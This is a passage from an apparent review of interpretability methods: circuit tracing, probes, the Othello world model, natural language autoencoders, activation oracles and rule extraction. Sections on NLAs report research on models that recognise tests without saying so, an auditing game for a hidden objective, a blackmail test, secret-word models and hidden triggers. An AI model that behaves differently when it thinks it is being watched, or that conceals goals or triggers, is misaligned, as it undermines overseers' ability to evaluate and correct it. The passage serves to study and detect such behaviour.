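Transcoders also make it possible to look for connections between latents that are the same for every prompt. The direct connection between two latents is the overlap between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. But millions of latents share the residual stream, so many overlaps are accidental. Two latents that are never active together can have a strong connection that never affects anything. This is the same interference that superposition causes between features, but here it occurs between latents. Filtering out pairs that are rarely active together helps, but it also removes real connections through which one latent keeps another inactive.

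Arithmetic is an exception. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku works along parallel paths. One combines the final digits, 6 and 9, into a 5. Others estimate the rough size of the sum. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a final 6, Claude answered 98, as if the final digits had been 9 and 9. (Suppressing the 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning would predict 92, so they advise against reading too much into such numbers.)

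They then restricted the connections to latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Latents for a 6 and a 9 promote answers that end in 5, whatever the other digits are. There is even a reason why such latents must exist. A latent's total input has one part that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second, so

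input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

A latent for "the sum is 5" would have to exceed its threshold for both sums on the left and for neither on the right, which is impossible. So the model needs an intermediate layer of latents for particular combinations, like entries in a multiplication table.

In this narrow domain, short rules of combination hold across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues could also plot each latent's activity for every pair of numbers, and in doing so they found that they had mislabelled several latents. One latent represented "6 and 9", but they had labelled it "the sum ends in 5" because such a sum came next in the texts they had read. They ask how much worse such mistakes must be for dozens of latents about refusing requests, where nobody can plot every case.

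### Latents near the cutoff

Thresholds can make a graph misleading even on its own prompt. In the invented example, suppose the threshold of the Austin latent is 1. If we remove the Texas latent, the total falls from 2.1 to 0.9, and going by the arrows, the Austin latent should still have a strength of 0.9. But 0.9 is below the threshold, so the latent switches off. Another latent, which was just below its threshold and therefore absent from the graph, might switch on.

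*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies small Pythia language models with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents. Switching off one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. For one pair of layers, the graph's predicted changes in the next layer's latents had a median error of 74% of the true change. Li cut this error to 12% by adding the predicted changes to all latents, including the inactive ones, and then selecting the k strongest again.

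The problem was much smaller with ordinary ReLU SAEs, where the standard graph's error was only 7.5%, because a latent that crosses zero starts from zero instead of jumping. Anthropic's JumpReLU latents do jump, but Li did not test them or any transcoder. The corrected graph was also worse at predicting the model's output. On a subject-verb agreement task, its error was almost twice the standard graph's and larger than the error from predicting no change. The latents that switch on or off typically add up to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the model's activations. In the model, a change in the part of the activations that the SAE misses cancels the excess, but the test held that part fixed. Some of the fragility therefore seems to come from the dictionary, not the model. This makes the graph a poorer guide to the model, since some of what it shows depends on which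 latents happened to be just above a cutoff.

### Counting characters

Circuit tracing has been most successful where researchers then replaced the latents with something simpler. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. Claude receives tokens rather than characters, and its input doesn't include the tokens' lengths. It still has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum from earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit. In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, including a space and a full stop, so Claude starts a new line.

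The attribution graph showed the order of these steps but split each quantity among many latents. Ten latents represented the character count, each active over a range such as 35–55 or 45–65. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude's activation vectors for every count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation, and the ten latents marked positions along the curve. Changing a vector's position within these six dimensions changed where Claude broke the line.

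The curve also explained a nonlinear step that the graph had frozen. An attention head scores an earlier token by comparing a vector from the current token with one from the earlier token. A simplified version has the current count i and the line width k on a circle, at angles iθ and kθ. If the head rotates the count by 8θ before comparing, the score is

cos((i + 8 − k)θ)

The score is largest when i + 8 = k, so the head responds most strongly when eight characters remain, whatever the line width. If each quantity were represented by a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the score would keep rising as the line filled up instead of peaking eight characters before the end. Claude has several such heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs can distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one of these heads could not do alone.

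The last step is easier because Claude represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to decide whether the word fits.

Unlike a graph for one prompt, this account applies to any line width, and it led the researchers to test inputs they might not otherwise have tried. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary prose, Claude miscounted and often failed to break the line. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

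Gurnee and colleagues call the extra difficulty of the first description a "complexity tax". The simpler description reduced that difficulty, though the network's size and nonlinear functions had not changed. Part of the difficulty that seemed to come from size therefore came from describing a curve as a list of separate directions. But the simpler description took a lot of work and depended on knowing what to look for. The researchers' first attempt, without latents, had failed because they were testing for the wrong quantities. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the analysis on openly available models and finds that automatic labels often miss the part that latents play in the counting. The number of characters in a line is also unusually convenient to study, since people already have the concept and can measure it exactly. Even here, several details remain unexplained,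 including how Claude combines the lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

### Changing the network or its units

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to trace from the start. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

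One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value selects the matching mark. The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have 41 in total, including those outside the circuit, which Gao and colleagues think is few enough that someone could have understood the components without knowing the task in advance.

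A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. This average falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

These networks still have nonlinear neurons and attention, so their success supports the suspicion raised by ARC's 432-parameter network that nonlinear units become hard to understand when each depends on many others. But a network with few connections also has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons, which could also explain the success. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. The smaller model was therefore not harder to understand because it had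 too many parameters in total, although the number of active connections could still make a network hard to understand.

Later work also finds that sparse weights make models easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, which is not true of dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows 20 randomly chosen neurons from another sparse model and reports that they encode clear, specific concepts.

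Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the frontier. They have tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. Editing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed which mark the dense model predicted. On harder tasks, concepts were spread across several neurons even in sparse models. The researchers also say that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

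Changing the network may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) traces circuits through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after a second weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix gave circuits about 100 times smaller. About 200 neurons account almost completely for how the model matches verbs to their subjects, roughly the same as the number of latents needed with an SAE.

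They also repeated the Dallas example. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in a different model with a transcoder. For five of the six, changing the group's strength altered the model's top answer as expected.

If neurons work as well as a learned dictionary, distributedness is a smaller obstacle to tracing these circuits than most researchers had assumed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also suggests this, describing many transcoder latents as "neurons in disguise". However, Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder latents clearly easier to interpret than neurons, though they tested only a version that ignored weakly active neurons. Other difficulties remain without the dictionary. Arora and colleagues also freeze attention and normalisation, and they say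 a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. Gao and colleagues cite two methods of this kind, by Braun and colleagues and by Bushnaq and colleagues, which write a network's weights as a sum of simple components, with the aim that only a few matter at a time. For example, the table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a table with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). On the input (1, 1), the second table gives (0, 0), so the first produces the whole output. On the input (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second produces the whole output. Only one component contributes to each of these outputs, although all four original weights contribute to both. This approach is attractive because a component is already a step in the computation. In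 a large network, someone would still have to explain how components in different layers interact.

### A network that plans

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is one of the more fully understood examples of a network that learned its own method. The player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Nobody programmed the network to plan, but it learned to do so by trial and error. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how it plans.

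The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the grid. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will later move in a particular direction. The "path channels" are these, similar channels for the player, and others that combine several directions. Together they contain the plan. The researchers tested this by erasing what channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not due to there being more path channels.

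The weights then show how the network builds a plan. It applies the same small table of weights around every square. If a box will move right from one square, it will arrive at the next, so the weights switch on the "right" channel there as well. Other weights extend the path backwards from the target. When a path meets a wall, a negative number appears at the obstacle and spreads back along the path, which erases the last few moves and makes room for an alternative. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

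This explanation covers steps that repeat across all puzzles, without removing the nonlinear units. It was easier to find because the network uses the same weights on every square and keeps each direction in separate channels, and because directions of movement are a familiar concept. The explanation is still partial. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels, and their account does not predict how many puzzles the network will solve, which is the kind of estimate ARC asks for.

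### When several circuits fit

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues raised the more basic objection that many different circuits can fit the same behaviour. Suppose two neurons both detect double quotation marks, and the network's output switches on if either is active. A circuit with either neuron alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly. But removing either one from the full network doesn't change the output, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters.

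Such redundancy is common. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) reports it in a small transformer that learns a made-up rule for rearranging symbols from a few examples and applies the rule to new symbols. One attention head supplies most of each answer, but two others do a similar job and partly take over after the third symbol. Tang and colleagues deliberately reduced the circuit until every remaining head had a different role. The reduced circuit shows clearly how the model can solve the task, but it leaves out some of what the model does.

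Different tools can also produce different circuits for the same prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two kinds of transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain of latents for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. The reduced graph is easier to read, but the researchers warn that it may hide a real process in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark keep strengthening each other.

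Two different descriptions can both be correct. For example, the ten latents for character counts and the curve they lie on describe the same thing. The objection matters when two circuits give the same outputs on the prompts studied but would give different outputs on others. It is strongest against a graph for a single prompt, because many different circuits could produce one output. It is weaker against the bracket circuit, which predicted a mistake on long lists that a circuit based on exact counting would not make. But even a general explanation can be wrong about a step that its tests don't cover, as researchers found with the clock explanation of modular addition.

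## What probes and activation readers remove

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, and often an engineer only wants to know one thing about a network, such as whether it represents a request as harmful. A probe can predict the answer from the network's activation vectors. Newer tools use a language model to describe the vectors in English. Both can detect information spread over many neurons, so what they still miss is a clue to how much nonlinearity and subsymbolic encoding matter.

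### A direction for a known concept

A linear probe for a yes-or-no question takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights and b is an offset. To train the probe, a researcher labels activation vectors with the right answers, then adjusts w and b, leaving the network unchanged, until p is close to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

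In the rotated code for redness and size, the two neurons' activations are redness + size and redness − size. A red object (redness 1) of size 3 gives (4, −2), and a grey one (redness 0) of the same size gives (3, −3). The first neuron alone cannot distinguish red from grey, because a grey object of size 4 also sets it to 4. But a probe with w = (4, 4) and b = −4 computes 16 − 8 − 4 = 4 for the red object and 12 − 12 − 4 = −4 for the grey one, which the sigmoid turns into 0.98 and 0.02. The probe has learned the direction for redness, along which size cancels out, so it can detect redness even though neither neuron represents it alone.

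A probe like this takes little compute to run and can be robust, as Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests showed. But someone has to supply the labels, so a probe can find only concepts its user already has and thinks to look for.

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then made up a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Cat", for example, might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

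| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons is hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real task, and it memorises so well that we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to represent grammar better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

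*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels measures only the probe. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Activations carry information about which word is present, so a probe that reads this information well will also do well on the random-label control task.

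A good control therefore has to test for the shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, inserts them into another run, and uses probes to predict which ones lead to a right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled versions, so they had picked up more than position.

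Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and the network may never use it. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes to match. The best-known experiments of this kind use a network that learned the board game Othello.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves such as "D3", so the training data never showed the board, but only 0.01% of the network's top predictions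 were illegal. It could not have done this by memorising games, because another copy, trained without any games that opened on C5, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer lowered the error to 1.7%. Their error stayed above 25% on the untrained network, so they were not simply computing the board state themselves. The results seemed to be clear evidence that the trained network encoded the board nonlinearly.

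Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. Their probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. The best accuracy at any layer was:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
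| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The old linear probes failed because a disc's colour is an XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is about to move, or if it is yours and White is about to move. No weighted sum of "mine" and "Black to move" can compute this, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The old probes' 75% accuracy is roughly what they would get by recognising the empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc, since about half the squares are occupied in an average position.

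To check that the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activations and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, slightly fewer than with the more complicated edits Li and colleagues had made using their nonlinear probes.

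So the network encoded the board linearly, using the ordinary concepts "mine" and "yours" rather than subsymbolic features. These concepts suit the task better than the colours because they make the rule for legal moves the same for both players. Researchers had chosen the wrong pair of familiar concepts, and Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

They also describe a case in which it is unclear which concept is the right one. Suppose a neuron in a network that computes gravity holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and the formula for gravity uses squared distance. A nonlinear encoding of one concept can thus be a linear encoding of another, and someone who finds that other concept no longer needs a nonlinear probe. But a convenient concept may not always exist. Nobody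 has found one that makes the onion representations in small recurrent networks easy to read with a linear map.

Smaller Othello networks show why the intervention matters. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer network plays legal moves about 95% of the time, and that linear probes read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger networks. But editing the internal board changed the moves accordingly only in a four-layer network, not in the one-layer network. Probing alone would have suggested that both networks used the board.

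A network might also keep a second copy of the board that the probe misses. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this by erasing the directions the probes had found in one layer, then training new probes. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options. This rules out another linear copy in that layer but not a nonlinear one.

Knowing how the network stores the board does not explain how it chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably has shortcuts that do not need the whole board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. This network can predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same position.

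The probes' directions also hide some of the structure of the board. With three options for each of 64 squares, there are 192 directions, and nothing in the list shows how they are related. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe based on Smolensky's tensor products. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty", and it reads a grid of numbers B from the activations. The score for a particular pairing is

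score = rᵀBf

This probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 56,582 learned numbers instead of 98,304, and editing B changed the network's moves as expected. The saving is modest because the vectors for the squares still need 52 dimensions. But the new probe shows that the same three labels apply to every square, which 192 separate directions don't show.

### A reader that is too powerful

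A more powerful probe might find nonlinear encodings that a linear probe misses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why using the most powerful probe available can go wrong, even when researchers also intervene on the network.

To test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, a researcher can learn an invertible map that turns each activation vector into a new list of numbers, and assign some of these numbers to one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces those numbers with their values from another input, maps the list back to an activation vector, and runs the rest of the network. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, the network seems to contain the variable.

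Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activation vectors, and that for each possible output, every layer has some vector that leads to it. Each activation vector therefore identifies its input. A flexible enough map can look up the input, calculate whatever variable the algorithm requires and, after a swap, choose a vector that produces the right output, even if the network itself never calculates that variable.

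They then tried this on the Pythia language models. Each sentence mentions two people, one of whom later gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's variable records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. With a sufficiently complex nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect even for models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. A linear map came close only for a fully trained model.

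The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new inputs. The experiments are more worrying because Sutter and colleagues measured the match on examples they had not used to train the map. They also found that simpler maps succeeded as a model's training went on, so the complexity a map needs is informative. But there is no accepted rule for how complex a map may be before it stops describing the network.

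The result makes it hard to test whether nonlinear encoding is a barrier. If any encoding counts, saying that a network encodes a variable may mean only that the network has not yet discarded the input. The claim becomes informative when the tool reading the activations is simple, or when it fails on an untrained network, as the nonlinear Othello probes did.

### From activations to English

A probe answers only the question that its user has asked. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in the place where it would normally receive the vector for a word, and writes a short description.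 The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the squared error

‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original vector and ĥ is the copy. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which a description earns a higher reward if it leads to a more accurate copy.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early experiments they turned into garbled text while the copies improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the text before each vector. They asked Claude to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. During later training, they penalised the verbaliser for moving far from this style. After training on the summaries, the copies accounted for 30–40% of the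 variation in the activation vectors, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the copies only slightly worse, so the two parts had probably not developed a private code.

The method can reveal things that nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, as if the model were treating the user as a native speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

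NLAs also helped in the game in which auditors look for a model's hidden objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the model's training data, an AI auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools and no NLA. The verbaliser may have had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model under investigation, and so started with that model's knowledge of its hidden biases.

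### Does Claude know that it is being tested?

Developers test a model's behaviour before they release it, but the tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves differently. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model check whether any of the NLA's descriptions of them referred to a test.

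Anthropic reports such references on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a destructive actions test in which Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

No one can directly observe what Claude takes a situation to be, so the team checked whether the measure responds to changes that should affect it. It was generally higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they pushed Claude's activations in a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic, though several of these differences could be due to chance. The percentages themselves are not reliable. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the NLA's output showed fewer signs of recognition than Claude's own words did,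 apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something inside Claude tracks the difference between tests and real use, but doubt that it has to be a belief about being tested. A state that represented only artificial wording or the typical format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes in the same way. The distinction matters for predicting Claude's behaviour, because if Claude reacts only to formatting, a real danger that looks like a benchmark could trigger its test behaviour.

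### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions often contain false statements, and that these did not become rarer with training. One description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about the general topic were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The team therefore reads the descriptions for themes and confirms important findings by other means. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, propose a partial remedy that requires a description to fit the whole range of activation vectors it could describe, not just one. This slowed the growth of false claims and bad writing during training.

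Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld argue that training does not check them either, because the score rewards a description for picking out the right state, whether or not it is right about what the state does. They imagine describing a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adding that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone might be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, in which case the description would score just as well if it claimed instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

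An intervention can test the rest of the description. When Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence in such cases comes from the intervention, not from the NLA's score. This seems right, but it is a reason to combine the methods rather than give up on NLAs, because without the description no one would have known which intervention to try.

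### Asking an oracle

Activation oracles, introduced by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues in *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), let a user ask questions about activation vectors in plain English. An oracle is a copy of the model trained further on about a million examples. In these examples, it uses activation vectors to answer questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, classify texts, or predict the words before or after a given point.

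One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies existing NLA verbalisers to models with secret words and finds the word in the descriptions at 14–27% of positions.

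All these readers may only reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says makes oracles hard to evaluate. To address this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave them prompts that contained only a person's name. The oracles correctly named details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for the openly available models, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The text did not contain the answers, so the oracles must have read some of them from the activations. But they were usually wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles tend to answer even when they have little information.

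An oracle can also guess an answer from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. An NLA receives no question, so an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether the user seems Russian. A probe is less convenient than either but needs much less compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every vector, which makes it impractical for monitoring everything a model does, while a linear probe computes only one weighted sum.

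### English words for unfamiliar concepts

A verbaliser is a large nonlinear network, so it can decode distributed codes and perhaps nonlinear ones. Like an SAE, it reads one layer at a time and does not explain the computation between layers. It is also as opaque as the model it describes, so nobody can check which part of a vector led to which part of a description.

It is harder to say whether an NLA overcomes subsymbolic encoding, because its output is always in English, whatever the vector contains. If the model uses a concept that people lack, the verbaliser could explain it at length, as a chess teacher might, or use the nearest familiar word, which would hide the gap. The training makes the familiar word likely, because the verbaliser begins by imitating summaries in which Claude describes a model's processing in familiar terms. The 20–40% of variation that the copies miss might contain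 unfamiliar concepts, but it might equally be ordinary details that did not fit into a short description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information cannot be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe it, even if other methods could detect it.

A good reconstruction score cannot settle this, because the reader of the description is another copy of the model. Models can share a meaning that a person would miss, as with Gemma's use of "lack". NLA descriptions still work after paraphrase and translation, which makes such misunderstanding less likely but does not show that people would understand them correctly. A better test would be to give people the descriptions and ask them to predict what the model will do on new inputs, much as the grandmasters had to predict AlphaZero's moves.

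## What rule extraction removes

Rule extraction replaces all or part of a trained network with if-then rules, a decision tree or a program. Unlike an English description of an activation vector, which can be wrong without anyone noticing, the replacement has to make exact predictions, which anyone can check by running it on the same inputs as the original. A replacement that was short, used familiar terms and always agreed with the network would overcome distributedness, nonlinearity and subsymbolic encoding at once.

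### Rules from weights, rules from answers

In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed a way to read rules directly off a network's weights. Their rules have the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". Suppose a neuron has an offset of −6, fires when its total is above zero, and reads five facts about a patient:

| Input | Fever | Cough | Headache | Tall | Left-handed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
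| Weight | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The method groups similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average and drops groups that are too weak to change the result. Here the three symptoms each get a weight of 4. Two symptoms give 8 − 6 = 2 and one gives 4 − 6 = −2, so the neuron fires if the patient has at least two of the three. A single rule of this kind, such as "at least 5 of these 10", can replace 252 ordinary if-then rules.

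This method works only if the weights fall into groups and each neuron is close to fully on or fully off. Towell and Shavlik started with networks built from rules that people had written, so many neurons had names before training began. In an ordinary network, the same method might produce a tidy rule about hidden neurons that nobody can interpret.

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1996, fits a decision tree to a network's outputs and ignores its weights. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples as the tree divides the data, but TREPAN can generate new inputs that resemble the training data and run them through the network. It first extends the branch where this should help most. To estimate this, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach the branch by the share of those for which the tree's output differs from the network's. A branch that receives 40% of inputs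 and differs on 10% of them scores 0.04, so TREPAN extends it before one that receives 5% and differs on half, which scores 0.025.

An oracle method works regardless of how a network distributes its concepts across neurons. But it would produce the same tree for two networks that compute the same answers in different ways, so the tree describes a network's answers but not how the network computes them.

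### Fidelity, accuracy and length

Extracted rules can be faithful to the network, accurate about the world, or short, and improving one often costs another. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules agree with the network, and accuracy is the share on which they are right. Suppose a neuron reads four on-off inputs, A, B, C and D, with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and an offset of −5.5, and that the right answer is "yes" whenever A is on. Over the 16 possible inputs, three candidate rules do as follows:

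| Rule | Conditions mentioned | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is on | 1 | 88% | 100% |
| At least 2 of A, B, C and D are on | 4 | 81% | 69% |
| A and at least one other are on, or B, C and D all are | 7 | 100% | 88% |

The longest rule copies the neuron exactly, including its mistakes on A alone and on B, C and D without A. The shortest rule is always right, so it is a better classifier than the neuron but hides both mistakes. The middle rule does badly because the weights do not form a group. These figures also depend on which inputs are included. If the two inputs that the neuron gets wrong never occur in practice, the shortest rule has perfect fidelity.

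### Small machines inside recurrent networks

A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads sequences. It has a fixed number of states, each symbol moves it from one state to another, and its final state determines whether it accepts the sequence. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a method that extracts an automaton from a network by running it on chosen sequences while also keeping a rough map of its hidden states. A learning algorithm builds an automaton that fits the network's outputs so far. When the automaton and the map give different results for a sequence, the method runs the network on it to see which is wrong, then corrects the automaton or refines the map.

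Weiss and colleagues trained networks to imitate random automata with ten states. Nearly all the automata they extracted from the networks had 10 or 11 states, though one had 155. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random sequences, including ones 1,000 symbols long. Some of the networks had hidden layers of 500 neurons, but a distributed code of this size didn't prevent extraction, because the networks behaved like ten-state machines. An older method, which divides each neuron's range into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks without finishing.

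The method had more trouble with a network that recognised simple email addresses. It made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but the search quickly found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". The automaton then grew to 134 states and was still little better than chance at predicting the network's answers on the training examples. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

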